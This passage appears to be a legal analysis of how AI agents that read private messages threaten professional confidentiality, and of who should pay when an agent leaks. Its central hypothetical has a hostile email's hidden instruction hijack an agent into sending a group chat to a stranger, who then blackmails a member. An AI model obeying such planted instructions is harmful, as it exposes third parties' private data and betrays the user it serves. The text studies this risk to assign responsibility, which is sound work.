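Some professionals have a duty of confidentiality, and an agent used by either the professional or the client can put that confidentiality at risk. A lawyer, for example, must protect what a client tells her. In the United States, legal privilege also lets the client keep those exchanges out of court, but the client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. A client who asks an agent to summarise his lawyer's messages may therefore weaken his case without realising he has shared them with anyone.

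The law is unsettled on how an AI plugin's access to messages between lawyer and client affects their confidentiality. Holland & Hart would ask whether the Apple Messages plugin processed any such messages, whether that exposed them beyond the client's device, and whether the client acted as if he expected them to stay confidential. The firm finds local processing reassuring but not decisive.

A client who lets an AI agent read his lawyer's letters could reasonably argue that he hasn't given up confidentiality, because the agent is a tool like the email service that already carries them. His opponent could reply that the email service only delivers the letters, whereas he chose to have another company's model read them. The company's terms on keeping and reusing the text would probably matter a good deal.

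Holland & Hart advises lawyers to talk to clients about who and what can read their devices, keep approval of each message switched on, use only the firm's devices for client communication, and avoid text messages for highly sensitive matters. It also says law firms should treat an agent with access to messages as something the firm has to control, not as a personal convenience. This advice is sensible, but if a client ignores the rest of it, only keeping the most sensitive matters out of text messages protects the lawyer.

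The same problem can be worse in medicine. A patient is free to show an agent messages from his own doctor. But if nurses discuss their patients in a group chat and one of them connects an agent, it may read about dozens of patients who aren't in the chat. The household exemption wouldn't protect the nurses because they are at work, and their hospital would probably be responsible for the disclosure.

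### Who should pay when a manipulated agent leaks?

Suppose a hostile email makes Niamh's agent send the group chat to a stranger, who then demands €2,000 from Tom to keep quiet about his depression. If Tom pays, he could try to recover the money from the attacker, Niamh, the agent's maker or the maker of her laptop's operating system.

The attacker is most clearly to blame, since he caused the harm on purpose and blackmail is a crime. But Tom may never identify him, and even if he does, the attacker may live abroad or have no money. Someone else will often have to bear the loss, and that will be Tom unless the law assigns it to another party.

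Niamh connected the chat, enjoyed the convenience and could have left that group out. If she had also switched off approval for outgoing messages, she would have removed a safeguard that might have protected Tom. But she couldn't see the hidden instruction, and people in experiments often approve harmful requests when an agent asks. The household exemption probably rules out a GDPR claim against her. Tom might sue her for negligence under national law, but a court may well decide that using a popular product in the ordinary way isn't careless.

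The agent's maker is in a better position to prevent the leak. It designed the agent, can test it against attacks and can limit where it sends data. It can also spread the cost of occasional leaks across millions of subscribers, whereas Tom has to bear his alone. Under the GDPR, he can claim compensation from a controller that broke the rules, for distress as well as financial loss, but he has to prove the damage. The company avoids liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible, and the Court of Justice held in the Bulgarian case that an outsider's attack doesn't prove this by itself.

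The company's best defence is that nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. If an attacker got past the best available protections, making the company pay would turn it into Tom's insurer, and users would then pay more or get agents that can do less. Current EU law partly accepts this argument, because it requires appropriate rather than perfect security. But the argument doesn't help a company that knew the risk and launched the product without proper limits. The company also can't use Niamh's acceptance of the terms of service as a defence against Tom, who never agreed to them.

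From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will treat software as a product, so the maker of a defective agent can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The rules cover the destruction of personal files, but a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. If the hijacked agent had deleted Niamh's photos, she might have a claim. Tom would have one only if the leak caused something like a medically recognised psychological injury.

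The case against the operating system's maker rests on the permission it offered. If Niamh had to give an agent access to her whole disk so it could find one message, the system made the leak larger than necessary, and Apple publicly acknowledged in October that this kind of access endangers the people a user writes to. But the operating system let Niamh choose and applied her choice, and another company's agent sent the data. Holding the maker liable for every app's mistakes would also give it a strong reason to shut out rival agents. The case would be much stronger if a bug in the system had let the agent read messages Niamh had refused to share.

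On balance, the agent's maker should usually pay Tom first, because he could do nothing to protect himself and the maker could do the most to protect him. It should then try to recover the money from the attacker, or from the operating system's maker if a fault in that system contributed. Niamh should share the cost only if she was plainly reckless, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that email.

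Tom would still have to connect the blackmail to Niamh's agent. Any of the twelve people in the chat could have leaked the material, and some of the others may use agents too. He would need the company's records of what the agent read and where it sent that information, so the ICO's interest in tamper-evident logs may matter as much to his claim as the rules on liability.
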